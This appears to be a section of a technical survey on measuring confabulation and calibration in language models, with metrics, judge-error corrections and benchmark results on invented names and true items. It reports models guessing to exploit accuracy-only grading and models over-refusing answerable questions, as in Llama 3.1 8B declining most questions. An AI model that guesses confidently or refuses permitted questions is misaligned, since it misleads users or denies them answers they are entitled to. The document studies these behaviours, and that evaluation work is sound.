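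Perfect scores need a correction because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. The usual one adds half an acceptance to the count and one item to the total, so 0 acceptances in 15 items becomes 0.5/16. A model with no errors then gets a d′ of 3.73 with 15 items per tier and 5.16 with 100, so values near the ceiling are comparable only between tests of the same size.

### Scoring confidence

The Brier score measures how far a stated confidence lies from the outcome. If a model gives a claim a probability p of being true, and the outcome o is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, then:

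Brier score = (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. A confidence of 0.95 in plate movement scores 0.0025, and a confidence of 0.40 in the cholarine claim scores 0.16. The average over many claims is lowest when a model states the probability it assigns to each one, so a model gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added the Brier score to the training reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* for this reason, since a reward for correctness alone doesn't penalise guesses.

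Expected calibration error compares confidence with results in groups. The scorer sorts claims into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of claims that are true, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |share true − average confidence|

If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and 0.3 to another 100, of which 10 are true, the gaps between the probability and the fraction true are 0.1 and 0.2. The calibration error is their average, 0.15.

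This measure works poorly for a tiered test. Every claim in the consensus tier is true, so the error there is 1 minus the average confidence. If the tiers are pooled, the error depends on how many items the builder put in each. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.6 to 30 consensus claims and 20 fabricated ones. Sixty per cent are true, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. If the builder doubles the fabricated tier and the model's confidence stays the same, the 0.6 bin holds 30 true claims and 40 false ones, and the model looks overconfident by 17 percentage points.

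Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions. They recommend also measuring discrimination, which exposes a model that gives every answer the same confidence. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a true claim gets a higher confidence than a false one, and its expected value doesn't change with the size of a tier.

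How the scorer measures confidence also matters. On 1,500 factual questions, Matta and colleagues asked a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters how likely its answers were to be correct. The stated probabilities barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.559). When the team instead sampled 16 answers to each question and used the share that agreed in meaning as the confidence score, the AUROC was 0.825. In the fabricated tier, however, a model could make up the same plausible detail every time, and agreement among samples would then give high confidence to a confabulation.

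### What to score on contested claims

Both measures need an outcome, but the field has not agreed on one for a contested claim. Counting the majority view as the truth would penalise a model whose confidence matches the actual division of opinion. Similarly, Lail (2026) holds in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* that a model that correctly predicts a split among human raters has made no error. A test-set builder could score at least three other things instead.

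The simplest rule for contested claims gives credit for any confidence between, say, 0.3 and 0.7. It needs no survey of experts, but it doesn't distinguish a model that knows about a dispute from one that has never heard of the subject, so a model that answers 0.5 whenever it is unsure would pass the whole tier. The rule also scores a claim that 35% of experts accept the same way as one that 65% accept.

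**The expert share.** Where a survey exists, its result can serve as the target. Imagine drawing one expert at random and using that expert's verdict as the outcome. If a share s of experts accept the claim, the expected Brier score for stating p is:

s(1 − p)² + (1 − s)p² = (p − s)² + s(1 − s)

The second term on the right is the same for every model, so expected scores differ only by how far the stated probability is from the expert share. Lower scores are better. If the expert share is 0.70, stating 0.70 has an expected score of 0.21. Stating 0.95 has an expected score of 0.2725, which is higher by 0.0625, or 0.25 squared. Stating 0.50 adds only 0.04, so a model that favors neither side scores better than one that is nearly certain of the majority view.

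The share of experts who accept a claim is not the probability that the claim is true. If every specialist in a field thinks a claim is 60% likely, and a survey asks them only to accept or reject it, they will all accept it. The share will then be 100%, although no one is more than 60% sure. Experts also read the same papers and learn from the same teachers, so a hundred experts who agree don't provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence. The majority can also be wrong, as when most geologists rejected the idea that continents move for decades before they accepted plate tectonics.

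A model that states 0.95 when the share of experts who accept the claim is 0.70 might therefore be overconfident, or it might have weighed the evidence better than the field has. The extra 0.0625 measures only the model's distance from expert opinion, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Asking about the share directly avoids this problem, because a survey can supply the answer to "What percentage of survey methodologists accept this claim?" The model's answer to a separate question about the claim's truth can still be worth recording, but nobody can score it until the dispute is over.

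A small survey leaves the share of experts who accept a claim uncertain, so if 35 of 50 accept it, a model's estimate of 60% or 80% may be right. Models may also predict this share poorly. Lail had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra predict how 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 pairs of sentences as consistent, contradictory or neither. Its average error was about three times the difference between one half of the labels and the other, yet its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100. The labellers were not experts and the task was about language, so the result doesn't apply directly to scientific disputes, but it shows that a model's confidence in a predicted split needs checking.

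**An explicit report of the dispute.** Scorers can instead check whether the reply says that specialists disagree. A finer scale would give some credit for stating the disagreement and full credit for accurately describing each side's position. This method requires only evidence that the dispute exists, not a measured share, and it covers what a user most needs to know. But a model can pass by adding "experts disagree" to every answer, so the rate is hard to interpret without the false balance rate from the consensus tier. The formula for d′ applies again, with reported disputes on contested claims as hits and reported disputes on consensus claims as false alarms. A model that reports a dispute on 70% of contested claims and 10% of consensus claims has a d′ of 1.81.

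Research on other kinds of uncertainty favours the explicit report over a single number. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of each of 539 questions: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers and one too vague to answer. They measured how well 16 kinds of confidence score picked out the bad answers from five models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is ideal. Asking the model for its confidence scored 0.611 on questions with a single answer but 0.262 on those with several. For example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two good answers, and splitting confidence between them doesn't mean that either is doubtful. Expert disputes are a different situation but pose a similar difficulty, because one number can't show whether a model is unsure because it lacks knowledge or because the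 field is divided.

A sensible scheme scores the contested tier mainly on whether the model explicitly says that experts disagree. For claims covered by a good survey, it also scores the model's estimate of the share of experts who accept the claim. Middling confidence is best reported as a description of the model's behavior and not scored.

### The penalty for guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that this rewards guessing. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so even a wild guess scores better on average if p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the preprint examines are graded this way. The preprint also argues that because developers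 choose between models partly on such scores, they end up favouring models that guess instead of abstaining.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026; *Nature* version) compares OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

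The proposed remedy is to take off points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the prompt. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. The expected score from answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. The penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The preprint prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula t/(1 − t) gives 3.) If a model is 60% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.6 under ordinary grading but 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 at the 75% threshold, where it does better to abstain. Giving t points for an abstention and nothing for an error creates the same incentive, and Kalai and colleagues use that version in their experiment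 because it is easier to understand.

The formula needs an adjustment in a tiered test, where abstaining is the right answer to an invented name and scores a point. Suppose an unfamiliar claim could be either settled or invented. If it is settled, accepting it scores one point more than abstaining. If it is invented, accepting it loses the point for abstaining and incurs the penalty L. Accepting therefore gives the higher expected score only when the probability that the claim is settled exceeds (1 + L)/(2 + L). This threshold is 50% with no penalty, 75% with a penalty of 2 and 80% with a penalty of 3. For a threshold of t, the test builder should set the penalty at t/(1 − t) − 1.

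A stated penalty gives a model a reason to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, but the model must also estimate that likelihood and act on it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested these steps on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, the threshold had almost no effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have produced many more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

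Without the extra line, some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which a model applying the rule consistently would never do. One model did this on up to 40% of questions. Moon also gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

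Larger models do better but still score poorly. Moon reports that the four frontier models in the *Nature* experiment, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored below a model that abstains on everything. These models came out in 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

These results mean that the wording of the instructions can affect scores on a tiered test. A prompt that offers "I can't verify this" as an answer may raise abstention in every tier, just as the explicit option in Bishop's survey cut opinions on a fictitious law. If so, c will rise while d′ stays the same. Running the same claims with and without the option shows which of the two has changed. Varying the stated penalty as well shows whether it affects the model's answers.

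### Judging free text

A fixed reply format makes scoring easy but misses confabulation in longer answers, and free text needs a judge. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability*, offer a scale for the purpose:

| Code | What the reply does with the invented item |
|---|---|
| 0 | Explicitly refutes it |
| 1 | Explicitly says that it cannot verify that item |
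| 2 | Discusses the topic but says nothing about the item |
| 3 | Treats it as real, with cautious wording |
| 4 | Treats it as real, without hedging |

Ninety-three prompts asked for more detail about invented claims, such as a CERN report on "time-reversal communication". One copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 drafted each answer under instructions to sound fully confident, and two more copies revised it. Three people then coded the final answers without knowing how the automatic measures had scored them. Answers coded 3 or 4 counted as endorsing the invented claim.

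The endorsement rate for the same 93 answers ranged from 6.5% to 19.4% across the three annotators, and was 10.8% by majority vote. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that allows for several raters and ordered categories, was 0.586, below the 0.667 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. A model's false acceptance rate could therefore appear to halve simply because a stricter annotator scored its answers. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use of Llama 3.1, because of the instructions for the first draft.

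Much of the disagreement came from one annotator's use of code 2, and the treatment of that code matters more than the choice of annotator. By majority vote, 27 of the 93 answers discussed the topic but never mentioned the invented item. Counting these answers as acceptances would raise the false acceptance rate from 10.8% to about 40%. Gosmar and Dahl kept them separate, which is best because such answers neither vouch for the item nor warn the user about it. Changing one coding rule would have raised alpha to 0.683 and cut the endorsement rate to 6.5%. Gosmar and Dahl kept the rule because they considered it bad practice to revise it after seeing the disagreements and report only the better figure. Builders can avoid this problem by first testing the rules on a separate batch of answers.

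A language model judge is cheaper and can work well on short answers. Moon's grader, a Qwen model, gave the same label that Moon and an instance of Claude had agreed on for 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies to factual questions. The figure was 83.8% for a simple program that compared the text with known answers.

Longer answers are harder to score. Gosmar and Dahl had model judges rate how clearly each reply presented the invented item as unreal or unverified, then compared the ratings with the human codes. A perfect match in rank order would give a correlation of −1, because high codes mean acceptance. Their original judge, another copy of Llama 3.1, reached −0.477. With rewritten instructions, it reached −0.599, and Google's Gemma 4 reached −0.772 with those same instructions. The silent answers account for most of the difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original judge rated them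 0.74 on average, closer to its 0.95 for outright refutations than to its rating for cautious endorsements. Gemma's average for them was 0.18.

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show which way it errs. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested several judges on whether answers went beyond or contradicted a source document. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and pplx, a much cheaper model that outputs only a verdict and a probability, had almost identical balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and on sound answers) of about 82.7%, but their errors were nearly opposite. Judges with these error rates would report very different results for a fabricated tier on which a model actually accepted 10% of the items.

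| Judge | Faulty answers missed | Sound answers flagged | Reported rate if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 35.3% |

The figure for pplx is close to the truth only because its two kinds of error happen to cancel. At a true rate of 50% it would report 36%. When people have labelled a sample of the answers, a builder can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them:

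true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

For GPT-6 Sol in the table, that gives (0.353 − 0.288)/0.653, or 10%. The sample has to come from the tiered test itself, because Liu and colleagues found that error rates varied widely with the kind of fault. Telling the judge which part of each item is invented also helps, because the judge may otherwise mistake an invented name for a real one and approve the answer.

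### How many claims a tier needs

If a model accepts none of 15 fabricated items, the 95% confidence interval for its false acceptance rate still extends to about 22%, because a model with that rate would have about a 2.5% chance of accepting none of them. With no acceptances in 100 items, the upper limit is 3.6%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes at least 72 items with no acceptances, and showing that it is below 1% takes nearly 370.

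Comparing models takes more claims. Suppose models A and B each answered 100 consensus and 100 fabricated claims. B's d′ is 0.59 higher than A's, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 1.3 if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The difference in c is 1.10, with an interval from about 0.75 to 1.45. These results would show clearly that B is more cautious, but not whether it is any better at telling consensus claims from fabricated ones. With 300 claims in each tier, the interval for the difference in d′ would narrow to roughly 0.2 to 1.0.

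Measuring calibration error also requires large tiers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a confidence of 0.5 to each of ten claims, chance alone produces an average gap of 12 percentage points between its confidence and the share that turn out true. Spreading 100 claims over ten bins therefore makes well-calibrated models look miscalibrated.

All these figures depend on the items being independent, which is not true of many sets. Gosmar and Dahl's 93 prompts combine only 16 invented claims with six templates, but their interval for the majority rate, from 5.9% to 18.7%, treats the prompts as independent. If a model that accepts a claim in one template tends to accept it in the others, the 93 prompts carry less information than 93 separate claims would. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers about the same claim, they are equivalent to about 27 separate claims, and with complete agreement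 they are equivalent to 16. *Represented but misread* calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of related texts, and the same method works for templates, paraphrases and matched sets of claims. Asking about one claim many times gives a better estimate of how the model treats that claim, but a precise estimate of how it treats invented claims in general requires more claims.

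## Tests with invented items, and true items as the check on over-caution

The most direct way to test whether a model confabulates is to ask it about something that does not exist. Several teams have done this with hundreds or thousands of invented names, and models treated the names as real at rates from below 1% to about 90%. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers asked the question and what they counted as acceptance. Only some teams also asked about real things, and without that check a low rate may mean only that a model declines most questions.

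### Names built from real parts

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, assembled 62,411 names of things that do not exist: 36,901 terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 names of events, places and creative works. Their program made each term by replacing half the words in a real one, sometimes with a blend of two real words. It turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", for example, by joining parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule". It made the other names by attaching a common pattern, such as "Battle for", to a rarer fragment, such as "Wagner".

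The program then searched Dolma, a collection of web pages, books, papers and code with more than 2.3 trillion tokens, for each name and kept only the names with no exact match. Dolma stops in 2023, so the search cannot rule out names coined later. A phrase can also make sense even if nobody has used it, such as "levamisole dermatitis", which is on the list. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model that explains the phrase is partly working out its meaning from the words rather than making something up. Two fluent English speakers rated the invented terms about as plausible and as specific as rare real ones, but found the invented events vaguer than real events.

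For each name, Jung and Gonen asked whether the thing existed, what it meant, when it originated and where. Unlike the first question, "Where did X take place?" assumes that X is real. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified whether each reply abstained, and all other replies counted as hallucinations. On 120 replies that four people also labelled, Gemini agreed with the annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another. This count is more lenient than a false acceptance rate, because a reply that the Battle for Wagner has no recorded date treats the battle as real but can still be classified as an abstention.

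All the models answered from memory. Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters were tested on the whole collection, and on average they failed to abstain on 16.2% of the questions about existence and 33.4% of those about meaning. The gap between models was much larger than the gap between question types. Google's Gemma 3 12B failed to abstain on 73.3% of the questions overall, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 7.3%. More models were tested on a subset of about 1,000 terms, and those results show how much the wording matters.

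| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 5.9% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, almost never claimed that an invented term existed, yet it answered nearly three quarters of the questions about where such a term came from. It must therefore have answered questions about the origin of many terms that it did not claim existed when asked directly. A test builder who asked only about existence would conclude that the model hardly confabulates.

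Llama 3.1 8B accepted more invented terms when asked whether they existed than when asked for a date, so a question that assumes an item exists does not always raise the acceptance rate. Jung and Gonen suggest that open questions, such as those about meaning or uses, allow more plausible answers than questions that ask for a particular year, and their results for questions about the dates of terms mostly fit this explanation. A tiered test should therefore put each invented name into several kinds of question and report the results for each kind separately.

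Larger models did not always accept fewer invented items. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models mostly improved up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version accepted 43% of the questions about where invented events and works came from, compared with 16% for the 14-billion version. Training in a subject did not reliably help either. MedGemma accepted 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model that Jung and Gonen tested it against. But SaulLM, a legal model, accepted 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64% for its own base model. The experiment does not show why the two specialist models differ.

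Even a good abstention can contain a confabulation, which a scorer will miss by stopping at "I have no record of this." Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions by hand and found that 23 went on to make specific claims about related concepts. In 11 of those 23, some of that information was wrong or made up.

Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often abstain when a web search finds nothing. They expect search to help less with rare real terms, where a few matches may not prevent a made-up answer, and in languages with less material online, where a search may find nothing about something real. Some organisations also cannot let a model search, for privacy or security reasons.

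### Invented bacteria, medicines and brands

Rates are much lower in a test where models only rate how much they know. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues gave 57 models 200 invented names for bacteria, in four sets of 50. The sets were pairs of English words ("Silver Pine"), pairs of Latin words ("Corpus magnum"), real genera with invented species ("Escherichia phantasmus"), and invented genera with real species names ("Pseudobacterium coli"). The models had to rate their knowledge of each name as limited, intermediate or extensive, and two of the three versions of the question also let them answer that they had no information. Münch and colleagues do not say whether the models could search.

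The leading systems answered "intermediate" or "extensive" for 0% to 0.5% of the prompts, and the weakest did so for about 65%. Counting "limited" as a failure too makes the range roughly 0.5% to 92%. Neither range is quite right, because "limited" meant knowing only basic facts or context. That could be an honest answer about an unknown species of *Escherichia*, a genus that includes one of the best-studied organisms in biology. "Limited" was also the most modest answer available in the version without a "no information" option.

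The 0.5% figure, like GPT-3.5's perfect score on the familiarity questionnaire, is weak evidence of what these systems would write if asked to describe the bacterium. GPT-OSS, for example, denied that terms existed and then gave their places of discovery.

The type of invented name also affects how often models accept it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models from 2024, answering from memory, on two types. The first type was 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, made by mixing words from real names, as in "Penapis lusitanica". The second was 1,950 names of businesses, events and products that language models proposed. GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the mixed names and 18.7% of the model-written ones, while Claude 3 Sonnet accepted 60.5% and 13.4%.

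The two sets differ in both subject and origin, so comparing them cannot show which matters. Model-written names may look invented to other models. Bang and colleagues found that models often recognised their own inventions as unreal, and to reduce this they had two models propose names and a third combine them. The team checked the mixed names only against the databases that supplied the parts, so a real but old or regional name missing from those databases could have been counted as invented. Whatever the cause of the difference, GPT-4o's published average of 42.3% would have been very different with more species and fewer shops.

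### Nonsensical questions about real things

A question can also be unanswerable even when everything it mentions exists. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench consists of 100 such questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* gives an example: how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings is due to the font weight of its invoices, and how much to the colours of its financial dashboards?

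An invented term refers to nothing real, and a search or a specialist glossary can reveal that. In the invoice question, fonts and earnings are real, and only the supposed connection between them is missing. A search would return plenty about both, so a model has to understand the subject well enough to see that one does not drive the other. In a tiered test, these questions therefore belong with false claims about real things, although they imply the claim rather than state it. A model should reply that the question rests on a mistake. The two kinds of question overlap somewhat, since Steel, whose website catalogues benchmarks, lists "plausible nonexistent frameworks" among the 13 techniques behind the questions.

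Three judge models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. Arena, a company that publishes rankings of AI models, reports results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning level but does not say whether the models could search. Clear pushback ranged from 2% of replies for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached 48%. Newer models have since replaced most of these. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and for several families it lowered the score. Arena suggests this is because developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so the extra effort goes into building an answer.

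Some of the 89-point spread may reflect how models phrase their objections. To earn the top grade, a model must identify the question as incoherent and decline to engage with it. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique that draws on 8,000 graded replies, argues that the score therefore measures a style of refusal as well as the ability to detect nonsense. A model that replied "neither has any effect on earnings" would have answered the invoice question correctly, but judges could reasonably disagree over its grade. The three judges agree only about 80% of the time. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also the top scorer, and models tend to favour text like their own.

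All 100 questions are nonsense, so the benchmark has no check on over-caution. A useful companion set would contain questions that sound just as odd but have real answers. For example, medical researchers have studied whether the colour of a tablet affects how well patients think it works.

### Plausible and implausible errors

Test builders usually assume that a more plausible falsehood is harder to reject. The corrupted science answers in *ReFACT* seem to support this. Wang and colleagues took 1,001 answers from Reddit's moderated forum AskScience and had a language model reverse a fact or replace a term in each. People then checked that each altered answer was still coherent but scientifically wrong. Nine models judged the texts from memory: four sizes of Gemma 3, three Llama 3 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

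When the models were shown one answer at a time and asked whether it contained an error, Gemma 3 27B did best, answering correctly 71% of the time. GPT-4o was right 67% of the time, and the smallest models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Gemma 3 27B did worse when asked to reason step by step. The models were also poor at finding the error when they were told there was one. GPT-4o located the swapped term in 47% of cases and, when shown where it was, supplied the exact original term in 28%. Across the seven open models, 61% of the wrong locations were unrelated in meaning to the actual error.

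Seeing the true and false versions side by side should have made the task easier. Under the usual signal detection assumptions, a judge that is right 67% of the time on single answers should pick the true one from a pair at least 73% of the time. GPT-4o did so 60% of the time. A bias towards the first or second answer could cause such a drop.

Uncertain labels make these scores less reliable. In a trial batch, only 57% to 58% of the altered answers passed human checking, and pairwise agreement between annotators was 73% on 100 samples. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore involve items that another annotator would have rejected. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the task tests whether they can find errors in text rather than whether they invent claims.

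Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SWORD*, tested the assumption about plausibility. They took 500 facts from Wikidata and made false versions by replacing the subject or object with either a random entity or one that fits the same relation. If the fact were "Paris is the capital of France", a random swap might give "Paris is the capital of oxygen" and a fitting one "Paris is the capital of Italy". Gemini 2.5 Flash turned every version into a sentence in each of eight languages. Five models then labelled each sentence true or false from memory: Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, Mistral Nemo, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

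The models rejected the plausible falsehoods at least as often as the random ones in 59 of 80 comparisons. In English they did so in all ten, by margins of 1 to 10 percentage points. Gaps in Wikidata are unlikely to explain this, because a plausible swap is more likely than a random one to be accidentally true, which would lower the models' scores on the plausible set. Park and colleagues think that the models rely on how familiar a combination of entities is, so a bizarre sentence falls outside what they have learned to judge. Their figures are consistent with that explanation but do not establish it. The pattern also varied by model. Gemini followed it in all 16 of its comparisons and Mistral Nemo in 8 of 16.

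The two studies do not contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues hid one altered phrase in an answer of more than 130 words, whereas Park and colleagues gave the model a single claim on its own. "Paris is the capital of Italy" may also be easy because it conflicts with two well-known facts, the capital of Italy and the country of Paris, while a plausible claim about an invented bacterium conflicts with none. Test builders therefore need to measure plausibility item by item, and cannot assume that every model will do well on absurd items.

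### Answerable questions beside invented names

Besides asking about invented names, Bang and colleagues gave the same 13 models 5,000 short questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, such as who played the flute on a particular album, and recorded how often each model declined to answer. If an attempted answer counts as treating the subject as real, the rates for real and invented items give a d′, which measures how well a model separates the two.

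| Model | Invented names accepted | Answerable questions refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 1.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 29.6% | 15.9% | 1.53 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% | 1.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 7.8% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 0.16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.8% | 63.6% | −0.09 |

Bang and colleagues observe that the two rates tend to move in opposite directions, as they would if models differed mainly in caution. The table shows that models also differ in how well they tell real items from invented ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku accepted similar shares of the invented names, but Haiku refused 15 times as many of the answerable questions. Llama 3.1 8B accepted few invented names, but it refused almost all questions, including answerable ones. It also had the lowest rate, 7.3%, of the six models tested on Jung and Gonen's whole collection. Jung and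 Gonen also asked about well-known real concepts, and the models that abstained most on invented concepts tended to abstain more on real ones too.

The d′ values are a rough guide because the two sets contain different kinds of question. A model's refusal to name a flautist doesn't show that it treated the album as invented, whereas a question about an invented animal requires only a description. Refusals were much rarer on requests for longer answers about better-known Wikipedia pages, at 23% for Llama 3.1 8B and 9% for Claude 3 Haiku. Attempted answers can also be wrong, as 45% of GPT-4o's were. A cleaner design would use the same question for an invented name and a real name of similar obscurity.

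A model that abstains more often does not always give fewer correct answers. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests what models know about entities in a knowledge graph. Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama made up answers for 30.0% and Gemma for 58.7%. Llama abstained on most of the rest, and these abstentions seem to have replaced fabrications rather than correct answers. Other models abstained far more often, with GPT-OSS 20B declining 55.9% of the questions, GPT-5-Mini 49.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 49.4%. Whether they were too cautious depends on how many of those questions they would have answered correctly.

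An instruction to abstain can cause needless refusals in models that otherwise don't make them. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, when told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, stopped giving unsupported answers but also abstained on 10% of the items they could have answered. The paper also includes a stress test of 100 questions with no supporting text, which could not have revealed these needless refusals because abstaining is always the right response there.

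Lech Mazur's benchmark makes the same comparison with documents. He gives models a text and asks 201 questions that people have confirmed it does not answer, along with others that it does. He reports a confabulation rate for the first group and a non-response rate for the second. In results from early 2025, Llama models confabulated less than many others but left more of the answerable questions unanswered. Mazur used language models to generate the first candidate questions, but only some had no answer in the text, so people had to check them. The task requires no search and little outside knowledge because everything relevant is in the document.

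### The Epistemic Honesty Quotient

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) comes closest to a mixed test of current models. Its 3,000 questions fall into four categories of 750, each with five subcategories of 150. The first category covers invented people, organisations, places, concepts and works. The second covers events after the models' training data ended, and the third covers true but very obscure facts. In the fourth, the model receives a document with one value blacked out and is asked about the missing value.

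Fourteen models answered in August 2026, with search, tools and conversation history switched off. Şenol and colleagues also excluded any reply for which the provider reported reasoning tokens, so the results do not describe these models as people use them with extended thinking. A program sorted each reply into one of four groups: abstention, hedged answer, direct correct answer or direct wrong answer. Three scores follow from this:

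- Restraint is the share of replies that abstain or hedge.
- Hallucination resistance is 1 minus the share of direct wrong answers.
- Calibration is 1 minus the expected calibration error, using only the direct answers.

The quotient weights them at 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25.

| Model | Restraint | Hallucination resistance | Calibration | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
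| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Scores on the invented items ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, the widest range of any category. GPT-5.4-mini answered most questions directly and was often wrong, but its stated confidence tracked its accuracy better than any other model's except Claude 5 Sonnet's. Claude 4.5 Haiku showed the opposite pattern. Users who can check answers might prefer a model like GPT-5.4-mini, but a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku would be safer for everyone else.

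The set contains 750 true items, but the scoring prevents them from acting as a check on over-caution. An abstention earns credit for both restraint and hallucination resistance, with a total weight of 0.75, while a direct correct answer earns credit only for resistance, with a weight of 0.45. Calibration aside, a model that can answer an obscure question correctly therefore scores better by abstaining. Claude 5 Sonnet gave direct correct answers to about 10% of all the questions. Had it abstained on those, the restraint and resistance parts of its quotient would have risen by about 0.03 in total. A model that abstained on everything would score perfectly on both parts, although its calibration, and so its quotient, would be undefined.

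The rule makes sense only if the models do not know the obscure facts, but they did know some of them. In that category, 23.6% of replies were direct and correct. A tiered test would put those items in the consensus tier and give full credit for a correct answer.

Şenol and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a control for one category. They restored the missing value in 259 of the documents and asked the question again. The models withheld an answer in 96.6% of cases when the value was missing and answered correctly in 99.2% when it was present, so they were clearly not just refusing. The invented names, recent events and obscure facts have no such control, so a high restraint score in those categories could come from good judgement, general reluctance or both.

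Success with documents may not carry over to invented names either. Of the 14 models, Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on the blacked-out documents and tenth on invented entities, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked eleventh on the documents and first on invented entities. The correlation between the two categories was −0.14, with an interval from about −0.55 to 0.31. Fourteen models are too few to show that the two abilities are unrelated, but neither kind of test can safely substitute for the other. For instance, a low confabulation rate on Mazur's documents is not good evidence that a model will question an invented law.

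The sorting program is also somewhat unreliable. Two people independently labelled 560 of the replies and agreed closely, but the program often mistook cautious replies for direct ones. In that sample it understated restraint by 14 percentage points on average. The shortfall was about 12 points smaller for the Claude models than for the rest, which exaggerated their lead. With human labels the four Claude models still took the top four places, though in a different order, so the broad ranking is more trustworthy than the gaps between models' scores.

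### True statements that models reject

Park and colleagues' test gives some evidence on whether models reject true statements outright, rather than only declining questions, because 500 of its statements in each language were unaltered facts. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 75% of these and Qwen3 8B accepted 61%. Both models rejected about 88% of the most plausible kind of falsehood, so they would look alike if tested only on false statements.

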